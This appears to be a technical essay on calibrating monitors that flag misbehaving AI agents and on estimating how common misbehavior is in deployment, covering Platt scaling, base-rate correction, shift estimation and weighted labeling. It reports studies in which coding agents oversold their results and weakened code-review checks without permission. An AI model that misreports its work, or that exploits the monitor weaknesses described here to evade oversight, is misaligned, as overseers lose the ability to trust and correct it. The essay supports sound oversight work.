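**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression with the raw score as its only input, learning a slope and a constant. John Platt designed it for a kind of classifier whose scores can be any real number, but many people now apply it to scores that are already probabilities. Phelps and colleagues proved that this cannot correctly adjust the probabilities of a classifier that is already calibrated on its balanced training data. The correct adjustment is linear in the logit of the score, whereas Platt scaling fits a line in the score itself. In their simulation, Platt scaling severely underestimated the probabilities of the cases most likely to be positive. Using the logit of the score as the input largely fixes the problem.

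Temperature scaling divides the logit by a learned number, the temperature. It can make an overconfident monitor's scores less extreme, but it adds no constant, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 regardless of the data. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) found that after temperature scaling, image classifiers' average predicted share of a class still differed systematically from the true share, even on new data of the same kind. Temperature scaling would therefore be a poor choice for a monitor whose scores are all too high.

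**Bias-corrected temperature scaling** adds a learned constant for each class. Alexandari and colleagues got better results when they used it before correcting for a new base rate. With two classes, as in a misbehavior monitor, it is the same as Platt scaling on the logit.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels. But if the highest-scoring cases in the calibration set are all misconduct, it gives them a probability of exactly 1. Their odds are then infinite, so correcting for a lower base rate, however low, cannot reduce them.

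Phelps and colleagues compared these approaches, except for plain temperature scaling, using calibration sets of 100,000 and 1,000,000 cases, which contain about 220 and 2,200 positives at a base rate of 0.22%. They also tried replacing the straight line in the logit with a flexible curve. The calibration sets had the same base rate as the test data, so the fitted methods calibrated the scores and corrected for the base rate in one step. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in hundredths of a percentage point. The average true probability is 22 in the same units.

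| Method | Accurate classifier, 220 positives | Accurate classifier, 2,200 positives | Overconfident classifier, 220 positives | Overconfident classifier, 2,200 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior correction alone | 0 | 0 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Platt scaling on the score | 4.5 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Platt scaling on the logit | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Flexible curve on the logit | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
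| Isotonic regression | 8.2 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 4.1 |

With a couple of hundred positives, Platt scaling on the logit is the best of the fitted methods, or close to it. The more flexible methods need thousands to be competitive, and few builders have that many confirmed cases of misconduct. This fits the rule of thumb in Allison (2012), *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, that 20 events are a problem, 200 may be enough and 2,000 are plenty, whatever share of the data they make up. However, when the simulated classifier was underconfident, with its scores pushed towards 0.5, Platt scaling on the raw score generally did best.

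### How high a probability the data can support

No correction method can make up for having too few test cases with the highest scores. Suppose 300 transcripts in a balanced test set score about 0.999, and all 300 are misconduct. That result is compatible with a true misconduct rate as low as 99.0% among transcripts with that score. At a base rate of 0.1%, 99.0% becomes 9%, so the operator can't tell whether a transcript with that score in deployment is probably innocent or almost certainly misconduct. Ruling out a corrected probability below 50% would take about 3,000 test cases with that score, all of them misconduct.

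The builder mostly lacks innocent transcripts, which are easy to collect. With a calibration set of 500 bad transcripts and 500,000 innocent ones, the builder can measure directly how often an innocent transcript scores 0.999. King and Zeng advised against collecting more than about two to five times as many negatives as positives, since each additional negative adds little. That is good advice for estimating the slope of a logistic regression if its shape can be trusted. A monitor's operator has less reason to trust the shape, because the scores that matter are extreme, and a curve fitted to ordinary cases mostly extrapolates at those scores.

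### Average calibration error

The expected calibration error is the usual summary of calibration. The evaluator sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, measures the gap between the average prediction and the actual rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. When misconduct is rare, nearly all the weight falls on obviously innocent transcripts.

Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts a day and correctly gives 999,000 of them a probability of misconduct close to zero. It gives the other 1,000 a probability of 90%, but only 100 of those contain misconduct, so the only probabilities anyone would act on are 80 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error is still just 0.0008, because it is averaged over all million transcripts. A monitor that gave every transcript the base rate of 0.01% would have an error of zero, but it would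 be useless for deciding which transcripts to investigate.

Other averages, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), have the same defect. Phelps and colleagues tested Platt scaling on the score and on the logit, using an accurate classifier and 2,200 positives. Both versions had a Brier score of 0.00213, although the typical error was about seven times as large for scaling on the score. An operator can get a better check by adding up the corrected probabilities of the transcripts above some high score and comparing the total with the number that reviewers confirm as misbehavior.

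Good calibration doesn't imply good detection either. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by language models, the method with the lowest calibration error (0.083) had an AUC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. The method with the second-highest AUC (0.638) had a calibration error of 0.372.

### Resampling and class weights

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examines how balancing the training data affects calibration. The researchers predicted which of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumor near the ovaries had cancer. About 20% did. They trained models on the original data and on versions balanced by discarding cases without cancer, duplicating cancer cases, or creating artificial cancer cases by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE).

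Balancing barely changed the AUC, which stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the models trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. The researchers measured this with the calibration intercept, the constant one must add to a model's logits to make its predictions right on average. It was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. Prior correction from 50% to the 19% in the training data would have added −1.44 to the logits.

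Simulations gave similar results. With event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, the median intercepts after balancing were at most −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5. The prior-correction formula gives −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60, so the change in base rate caused most of the harm. Refitting the constant on the original data brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one case where the model had 24 predictors and about 25 events to learn from. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent duplication, also made predictions too extreme, which is a slope error that refitting the constant can't correct.

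Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied only logistic regression. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on SMOTE, describes later work by Carriero and colleagues on other machine-learning algorithms. In that work, models trained without balancing were always at least as well calibrated, and recalibration could not always correct the calibration of models trained with balancing. The review also found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported a measure of calibration, so that literature offers little evidence about how a balancing technique will affect a model's probabilities.

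These medical results are evidence against balancing a sample that was already representative. Builders of misbehavior monitors seldom have such a sample and can hardly avoid training on data enriched with misbehavior. The results still suggest keeping all available innocent cases, avoiding artificial positives where possible, and never treating raw scores as probabilities in deployment. Class weights require the same caution, because a positive with a weight of ten affects training much as ten copies of it would.

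### Prompted judges

The formula can't correct a prompted judge's answer of "95%" because there is no π_old to put into it. The judge was not trained on transcripts with a known share of misconduct, and its percentage depends on its general training and the wording of the prompt. Quan and colleagues prompted their judge to estimate how likely the user would be to want the transcript brought to their attention. A cautious user might want to see a transcript that has a 5% chance of being a hack, so even a perfect estimate need not equal the probability of misconduct.

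The operator therefore has to fit the constant, and preferably a slope as well, on labelled traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, the operator would have to label about 20,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find 20 positives. But King and Zeng note that logistic regression remains valid if the researcher samples at random within groups defined by the explanatory variable, which here is the judge's score. The operator can therefore label many high-scoring transcripts and fewer low-scoring ones. If the judge performed like the monitor in the running example, about 1,130 alarms would contain 20 positives. With only 20 positives, the fitted odds could easily be 1.5 times too high or too low, and with 200 they could still be off by 15%.

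Adding a constant may also be too simple, because judges tend to compress the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that several judges' scores fell further below human raters' scores as quality rose. For Gemini, the shortfall grew from 0.59 levels in the lowest band to 1.09 in the highest. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 law exam essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although human examiners used the range in between. No calibration method can separate cases that a judge scored the same.

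Tied scores also limit the choice of threshold. Alfano and colleagues treated their judges' 0-to-100 scores as positions on a scale and set cut-offs using labelled transcripts. At a cut-off meant to flag up to 1% of 3,846 benign transcripts, or 38, the judge Kimi K3 flagged 23. An operator who changes the scale to reduce ties will probably need to recalibrate the judge, because *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores on subjective tasks were not fully consistent across scales.

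### Calibration in RH-Detect

Fine-tuning gives a judge a training base rate, but Quan and colleagues found that it can make the judge's probabilities worse. They held out each of their six datasets in turn, training their YES-or-NO classifier on the other five and testing it on the one held out. On average across the held-out datasets, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.859 to 0.895 and slightly lowered the expected calibration error, from 0.213 to 0.192, but it slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.180 to 0.190.

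The negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors most heavily, worsened from 0.550 to 1.373. A monitor that always output 50% would score 0.693. Fine-tuning had made the model better at ranking cases but far more confident in some of its mistakes. About half the cases in each dataset are hacks, so a changed base rate can't explain these errors, and prior correction would carry them into the deployment probabilities.

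The average also hides large differences between datasets. After fine-tuning, the calibration error was 0.031 on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which the model can tamper with the test, and 0.430 on TRACE, which contains long coding sessions. A calibration curve fitted on one would be badly wrong on the other. This is the strongest reason for operators to calibrate a monitor on their own traffic, even when it comes with a good calibration plot.

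Quan and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning to write out a probability, with a reward of one minus the squared error. In principle, calibrated answers maximize this reward, and because about half the training data were hacks, an operator would know which base rate to correct from. This training raised the AUC on the held-out dataset by 0.018, which was not statistically significant, and they reported no calibration results.

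### What correction cannot change

Prior correction shifts every logit by the same amount, so it doesn't change how transcripts are ranked. Flagging everything with a corrected probability above 50% flags the same transcripts as a raw score threshold of 0.999. The accuracy that Saerens and colleagues gained came from moving the threshold. Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the ranking, and isotonic regression can only merge neighboring cases into ties. Corrected probabilities help in choosing a threshold, but they don't change the available combinations of recall and false positive rate.

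An operator who knows where misconduct is concentrated can improve on a single base rate by using a separate one for each kind of traffic. In the earlier example, long coding jobs made up a tenth of the traffic and contained 900 of the 1,000 bad transcripts. If label shift holds within each kind of traffic, a score of 0.95 on a coding job corrects to 15%, while a score of 0.999 on anything else corrects to 10%. The coding job should therefore be reviewed first, despite its lower raw score. The correction does not change the order among coding jobs.

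## Estimating how common misbehavior is in deployment

Prior correction requires the base rate of the traffic, which an operator who has just switched on a monitor doesn't know. The operator can estimate it from the monitor's verdicts on unlabeled traffic and the error rates from the builder's test, or by labeling a sample of the traffic. The first method takes almost no effort, but at a base rate near 0.1% it works only if the operator knows the false positive rate very precisely.

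### Subtracting the false alarms

The flag rate is the share of traffic that sets off the alarm. It is the sum of the real alarms, π·r, and the false ones, (1 − π)·f. Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen, who described it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

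Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 5,085 of 100,000 transcripts. The estimated rate of misbehavior is (0.05085 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.1%, which is correct and doesn't require anyone to read the transcripts. But the number of flags varies by chance between batches of 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 69. Dividing by r − f gives a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 0.26%. With a full day's million transcripts, the standard error falls to about 0.026 points.

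That calculation assumes that the false positive rate is exactly 5%. If the operator believes it is 5% and is slightly wrong, the estimate can be useless. In every row of this table, the true base rate is 0.1% and recall is 90%.

| True false positive rate | Flags per 100,000 | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 4,086 | −1.1% |
| 4.9% | 4,985 | −0.02% |
| 5.0% | 5,085 | 0.1% |
| 5.1% | 5,185 | 0.2% |
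| 5.5% | 5,585 | 0.7% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Errors in recall matter much less. If the monitor really caught only 70% of misconduct, the estimate would be 0.08%.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a formula that covers all three sources of error. They work at Pinterest, where they measure how often users see content that breaks the platform's rules. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimate is approximately

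[Var(flag rate) + π²·Var(r) + (1 − π)²·Var(f)] / (r − f)²

At a base rate of 0.1%, the formula multiplies the variance of recall by a millionth and the variance of the false positive rate by almost 1. The builder measured the 5% false positive rate on 500 innocent transcripts, so the estimated base rate has a standard error of about 1.15 percentage points, more than ten times the base rate. Monitoring more traffic hardly reduces this error.

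Testing the monitor on 10,000 innocent transcripts would reduce the standard error to about 0.27 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a base rate of 2% but not to distinguish 0.1% from zero. To reduce it to 0.025 points, the operator would need roughly two million transcripts of traffic and another two million known to be innocent. So Hall and Thompson's view that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating average rates of bad behavior is plausible at the 3% to 4% base rate implied by their results, but much less plausible for rare sabotage.

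The traffic itself can't serve as the sample of innocent transcripts, even though 99.9% of it is innocent. The false positive rate measured on it includes the correct alarms, so subtracting that rate from the flag rate gives an estimate of zero. If an operator uses last month's traffic instead, the subtraction shows only how much the base rate has changed since then.

Changes in the misbehavior rate are easier to estimate than the rate itself, because a constant false positive rate cancels out when one flag rate is subtracted from another. Comparing two days of a million transcripts each gives a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points for the change, small enough to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% most of the time. But a change in innocent traffic can also change the flag rate. If customers start giving their agents harder tasks and the false positive rate rises from 5.0% to 5.1%,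 misbehavior will appear to have doubled.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

An operator may want separate base rates for reward hacking and sabotage, using a monitor that sorts transcripts into those two classes and a third for innocent work. Lipton and colleagues solve this more general problem with a method they call black-box shift estimation. The builder uses labeled data to measure how often the monitor gives each verdict to cases of each true class. These rates form a confusion matrix C, with a column for each true class and a row for each verdict. The operator then measures the share of the traffic that receives each verdict. Under label shift,

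(shares of verdicts) = C × (shares of true classes)

so multiplying the shares of verdicts by the inverse of C gives the shares of the true classes. For the running example, the matrix equation is just a pair of ordinary ones:

0.90·π + 0.05·(1 − π) = 0.05085

0.10·π + 0.95·(1 − π) = 0.94915

Inverting the matrix gives π = (0.95 × 0.05085 − 0.05 × 0.94915) / 0.85, which is again 0.1%. The denominator, 0.85, is the determinant of the matrix. For two classes the determinant is always r − f, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the two-class case of black-box shift estimation. Lipton and colleagues learned only after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the same estimator as early as 1966.

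The method works with uncalibrated scores and even a poor monitor, as long as the matrix C is invertible. With two classes, this means that recall must differ from the false positive rate. If C is barely invertible, the estimates are very noisy. For example, if the monitor gives almost the same mix of verdicts to sabotage as to reward hacking, the estimated total may be reasonable while the split between them is nearly arbitrary.

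Lipton and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. The bound is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the labeled data grow and another that shrinks as the unlabeled traffic grows. So even with unlimited traffic, an operator still has the error that comes from the limited size of the builder's test set.

### Maximum likelihood

Both estimators above throw away the scores and keep only the verdicts. Saerens and colleagues described a method that uses the scores. It searches for the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely, by repeating two steps:

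1. Correct every score from the old base rate to the current guess, using prior correction.
2. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the next guess.

The first guess is the base rate of the training data. Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation-maximization, or EM. If the current guess is right, the corrected scores are correct probabilities, and their average should equal that guess. If the average differs, the guess was wrong.

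In the running example, a transcript can get only two calibrated scores. If the monitor raises an alarm, the score is 94.7%, the monitor's precision on the balanced test set. If it doesn't, the score is 9.5%, because 50 of the 525 transcripts it cleared in that test set were bad. In the deployment traffic, 5.085% of transcripts get the higher score and 94.915% get the lower one.

The first guess is the old base rate of 50%, so the first round leaves the scores unchanged. Their average is 0.05085 × 0.947 + 0.94915 × 0.095, which is about 13.9%. In the second round, correcting to a base rate of 13.9% changes the two scores to 74% and 1.7%, and the new average is 5.4%. The next three rounds give 3.1%, 2.2% and 1.7%, and the estimate eventually converges to 0.1%, the same answer as before. The answers match because, with only two possible scores, the scores give EM no more information than the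 flag rate does.

EM converges slowly when misconduct is rare. The estimate is still 0.4% after 20 rounds, and it takes about 50 to reach 0.2%. An operator who stops as soon as a round changes the estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points will stop at about 0.3%, three times the true rate. The operator can easily avoid this by using a standard optimizer instead of EM. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood is concave, meaning it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck.

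The method is much more useful when the monitor gives graded scores. Suppose the alarms fall into an upper band, with 50% of misconduct and 0.1% of innocent transcripts, and a lower band, with 40% of misconduct and 4.9% of innocent transcripts. Recall and the false positive rate are still 90% and 5% overall. But with 100,000 transcripts, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate falls from 0.08 points to about 0.024, because nearly all the information is in the upper band. An operator could do about as well by counting only the upper band and applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to it. Either way, the builder would have to measure the upper band's 0.1% false positive rate accurately, which takes tens of thousands of innocent transcripts.

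Maximum likelihood also requires calibrated scores, and at low base rates it is very sensitive to small errors in them. Rounding the two scores in the running example to 95% and 10% changes each by at most half a percentage point, but the estimate then converges to 0.45% instead of 0.1%.

As a partial remedy, Alexandari and colleagues suggest taking the old base rate to be the average score on held-out data instead of the share of positive labels there. Otherwise, the method can report a change in the base rate when there has been none. In the rounded example, the average score on the balanced test set is 50.4%, and using that as the old base rate lowers the estimate only to 0.35%. However, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere got better results by counting labels when the scores were uncalibrated (*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, 2026). The two versions agree if the calibration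 method makes the average score match the share of positives, so an operator who uses such a method can ignore the disagreement.

### Regularized and Bayesian estimators

Regularized estimators limit the noise that comes from inverting an uncertain matrix. The best-known one, regularized learning under label shift (RLLS), adds a penalty that grows as the estimated class shares move away from those in the training data. This gives noisy measurements less weight, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample. But misbehavior monitors are often trained on data that is 50% misbehavior, so the penalty pulls the estimate towards a share known to be wrong for deployment.

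A Bayesian estimator lets the operator choose a more sensible starting point. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) treats both the class shares and the confusion matrix as unknowns with prior distributions. Its method produces a range of plausible base rates with a probability for each. The estimate can't be negative, and the range for a class stays wide if the data contain little information about it. In the running example, with 500 innocent test transcripts and a prior that treats all base rates as equally likely, the range would run from zero to about 2%, which reflects the uncertainty better than an estimate of 0.1%.

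*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) extends the Bayesian approach to problems with many classes, where some are so rare that the confusion matrix is hard to invert. The method links similar classes in a graph and pulls their estimated shares towards each other. This might help a monitor that distinguishes a dozen kinds of reward hacking with few examples of each. Linking misbehavior to benign behavior would be a mistake, because it would again pull the estimated base rate towards 50%.

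### How the methods compare

Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on image classification. They changed the mix of classes in the test data, estimated the new mix and measured the error in each class's weight, which is its new share divided by its old one. The table shows the median squared error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under the most extreme shifts, with 8,000 images for calibration and 8,000 for testing. All the methods in the table used the classifier's full scores.

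| Method | Uncalibrated scores | Bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift estimation | 0.00092 | 0.00104 |
| RLLS | 0.00090 | 0.00093 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.00795 | 0.00022 |

Maximum likelihood is the best of the three methods when the classifier is calibrated and the worst when it isn't. Calibration hardly affects the other two, which measure the classifier's errors directly.

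Garg and colleagues explain why maximum likelihood is more accurate. Using a confusion matrix, they showed, amounts to calibrating the classifier very coarsely, because it treats all cases with the same verdict as equally likely to belong to a class. When they ran maximum likelihood on these coarse probabilities, it did about as well as black-box shift estimation. With finer calibration, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the older methods, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage comes from the detail in the scores, so it is lost when a monitor outputs only YES or NO.

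Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different procedure, LEIP. It first accepts the classifier's most confident predictions and counts the classes among them. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence, correcting each prediction for the class shares counted so far and adding the most likely class to the count. A final pass corrects all the predictions and counts again. On CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected temperature scaling, 2,500 calibration images and the most extreme shifts, the average squared error was 0.0021 for LEIP, 0.0032 for maximum likelihood and 0.0047 for RLLS. On handwritten digits with plain temperature scaling, LEIP was slightly worse than both.

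Despite these results, LEIP looks unsuitable for rare misconduct, because it counts a transcript as misconduct only if misconduct is more likely than not. In the running example, the first count would put misconduct at 5.085%, the flag rate. Correcting to that base rate gives each flagged transcript a 49% chance of being misconduct, so the final pass would count every one as innocent and give an estimated base rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect when they used estimated class shares to correct the classifier's predictions. Under the most extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly but average recall across the classes fell considerably, because the corrected classifier missed more rare-class cases.

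None of these comparisons reports results for a class as rare as one in a thousand. The lowest share Alexandari and colleagues set for a particular class was 1%, for one of the ten handwritten digits. The methods almost tied in that test, with squared errors of 0.00052 for calibrated maximum likelihood and 0.00055 for the other two. Garg and colleagues also went down to 1%, in a two-class simulation where they gave the method the exact probabilities. The rarest classes made up 2.5% in the tests where Ziegler and Czyż varied the class shares. Zhang and colleagues generated class mixes at random, and some classes in the most extreme mixes had shares close to zero, but the published errors are averages over all ten classes.

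These averages can make the methods look more accurate than they would be for a monitor. In the handwritten-digit test, a squared error of 0.00052 in the weights means a typical error of 0.023. Each digit originally made up about 10% of the data, so the typical error in a class's share was about 0.23 percentage points. That error would be excellent for a class that makes up 10% of the data and tolerable for one that makes up 1%, but it is more than twice the share of a class that makes up 0.1%.

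### Labeling a weighted sample

Labeling a random sample requires no assumption about label shift, because the labels come from the deployment traffic itself. But with a budget of 10,000 labels and a base rate of 0.1%, the operator would find only about 10 bad transcripts, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points.

Importance-weighted sampling uses the monitor to choose more suspicious transcripts and then corrects for having done so. If transcript i had probability pᵢ of being drawn and yᵢ is 1 for misconduct and 0 for innocence, the estimated base rate is

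Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

A transcript that was ten times as likely to be drawn for labeling counts a tenth as much in the estimate. The monitor's score affects only which transcripts get labels, so a bad monitor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Suppose the operator in the running example draws 5,000 of the 10,000 transcripts from the day's 50,850 alarms and 5,000 from the 949,150 cleared transcripts. The 5,000 alarms will include about 88 bad transcripts, and the standard error falls to about 0.017 percentage points. A plain random sample would need roughly 36,000 transcripts to match that. If the operator instead drew 9,500 alarms and 500 cleared transcripts, they would find more misconduct, but the standard error would rise to 0.044 points, worse than with a plain random sample of 10,000. Most of the error would come from the cleared transcripts, because a single bad one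 among the 500 would count as about 1,900 bad transcripts in the day's traffic.

Dobi and colleagues use this approach every day at Pinterest, with language models as labelers. They draw each item with a probability roughly proportional to its number of views times its risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. They label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each area and can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average.

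Pinterest doesn't publish its violation rates, so Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations. Using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrated sampling on the riskiest items, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, even though violations made up 20% of the sample. When they made the score much worse at recognizing violations, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. This is the main advantage over the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which becomes biased when the monitor's error rates change.

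These estimates assume that the labels are correct. A language model that labels transcripts is also a monitor, with its own recall r and false positive rate f, so if the true base rate is π, the measured rate is again π·r + (1 − π)·f. Dobi and colleagues point out that false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare. If 0.1% of items are violations, and the labeler has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other items, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, and about half of the measured violations are false. Missing 10% of violations, by contrast, lowers the estimate by only 10%.

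Weighted sampling reduces only sampling error, not the error from the labeler's false positives. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to minimize false positives while requiring a minimum level of recall. They recommend applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the labeler's results once its false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. A labeler with a false positive rate of 0.1% would need the correction whenever the measured prevalence was below about 1%.

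The correction requires an accurate measurement of the labeler's false positive rate, which takes many innocent cases that people have checked. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points takes about 25,000 such cases. They should come from the same weighted sample, with the same weights applied, because the labeler may make more mistakes on high-risk items. If it does, a convenient set of test cases would give the wrong rate.

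A single human review is not reliable enough to establish that an item is misconduct. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language-model labels had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the innocent test items. In another area, the models' rate was 0.6 points higher than the reviewer's. The test sets probably contained more borderline items than ordinary traffic does, since Dobi and colleagues report that most of their labelers' false positives are close to the policy line. Even so, if the human false positive rate on ordinary traffic were anywhere near 2.7%, false positives would far outnumber real cases at a base rate of 0.1%. An operator should have a second person check every apparent case of misconduct before counting it, which takes little work because there are so few.

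### Two collections of coding sessions

Zhang studied 8,600 coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Some were from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the others were from Transluce's own work with coding agents. The headline rate of around 2% applies to only one of these sources. Zhang looked for two behaviors. "Overselling" means giving the user a false or overconfident picture of the work, such as reporting that tests pass when the agent never ran them. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check or review process without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

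| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Each figure is based on between 3,600 and 5,000 sessions. The 0.0% is rounded and represents at most one case in 3,671 sessions. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.15%, which is still less than a twelfth of the rate in SWE-chat.

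The labeler was a language model, Claude Opus 5, with a long written rubric for each behavior, so false positives could have inflated these rates. To avoid them in severe cases, the team had a second model argue that each severe case was innocent and decide whether to overturn the verdict, then reviewed the disagreements while refining the rubrics. Even if every severe verdict in Transluce's own sessions was wrong, the labeler's false positive rate for severe cases there was only about 0.1%. If it was similar in SWE-chat, nearly all of the 1.9% is real. It may have been higher in SWE-chat, because a labeler can misread a review rule only in sessions that have one. The rates may also be too low, because the labeler marked a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and Zhang found that lies of omission were especially hard to catch.

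Some of the difference between the collections probably comes from how people used the agents. Many coding sessions involve no review process, so there is nothing for the agent to evade. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Removing those 41 cases while keeping the session count the same would lower the rate from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Sessions from the same user are not independent, so a confidence interval that assumes they are will be too narrow. Another sample of the same size with different users could easily give a noticeably different rate.

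The base rate depends at least as much on how misbehavior is defined as on the user. In SWE-chat, overselling of any severity was about 19 times as common as severe overselling. An operator who takes a base rate from someone else's study therefore has to check that the monitor's labels follow the same definition.

Even if two developers define misbehavior the same way, one's base rate may be badly wrong for the other. Suppose two companies each run the monitor from the running example on a million transcripts a day, one with a base rate of 1.9% and the other with 0.1%. They would get similar numbers of alarms, 66,150 a day for the first and 50,850 for the second, but 17,100 of the first company's alarms would be real and only 900 of the second's. If the second company used the first one's base rate, it would expect about one alarm in four to be real, but only one in 56 would be.

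## Checking whether only the base rate has changed

Every formula so far uses the recall and false positive rate from the builder's test and assumes that both stay the same in deployment. But deployment traffic usually differs from the test set in more than how common misbehavior is.

Real misconduct may be subtler than the synthetic or requested misconduct in the test set, or the kinds of misconduct may occur in different proportions. Either would change recall. Innocent traffic may also contain odd cases missing from the test set, which would change the false positive rate.

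### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers described this problem in 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* warned that a test can look better than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a marker for bowel cancer. As Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett recount in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, an early study found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer and much lower levels in healthy people. Later studies included patients with less advanced cancer or other bowel disorders, and the test did so much worse on these patients that doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening.

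Recall can vary widely even within one clinic. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) describes a dipstick test for urinary infections in 366 patients. Before the test, clinicians estimated each patient's chance of infection from the symptoms. The dipstick detected 92% of infections in the 107 patients with an estimated chance above 50%, but only 56% in the other 259.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree and that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off. They simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, few people were near the cut-off, as can happen when a study takes its patients from a hospital and its healthy volunteers from elsewhere. The test had a recall of 98%, a false positive rate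 of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 98. In the other, severity varied smoothly across the population, and the same kind of test had a recall of 85%, a false positive rate of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 17.

A monitor test set with equal numbers of bad and innocent transcripts resembles the study with hospital patients and outside volunteers, because the builder collects the two groups separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that sampling this way tends to select cases whose true status is unusually clear.

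Accuracy also varies with prevalence among studies that didn't sample this way. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, prevalence was significantly associated with recall or the false positive rate. On average, the false positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. For some tests, the difference between the lowest- and highest-prevalence studies reached 40 points.

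A larger analysis by Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, covers 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. At high prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly identifying a healthy one were 0.47 times as high. If the monitor in the running example followed this pattern when moved from the test set to the lower-prevalence traffic, its recall would fall from 90% to 86% and its false positive rate from 5% to 2.4%. Its precision would then be 3.4% rather than 1.8%.

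An operator shouldn't count on that improvement. Murad and colleagues excluded studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, but builders assemble most monitor test sets by collecting the two classes separately. Moving from such a test set to real traffic could well raise the false positive rate, as in the simulation. The medical evidence is a good reason to expect the error rates to change, but it doesn't show in which direction.

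### Subtler misconduct

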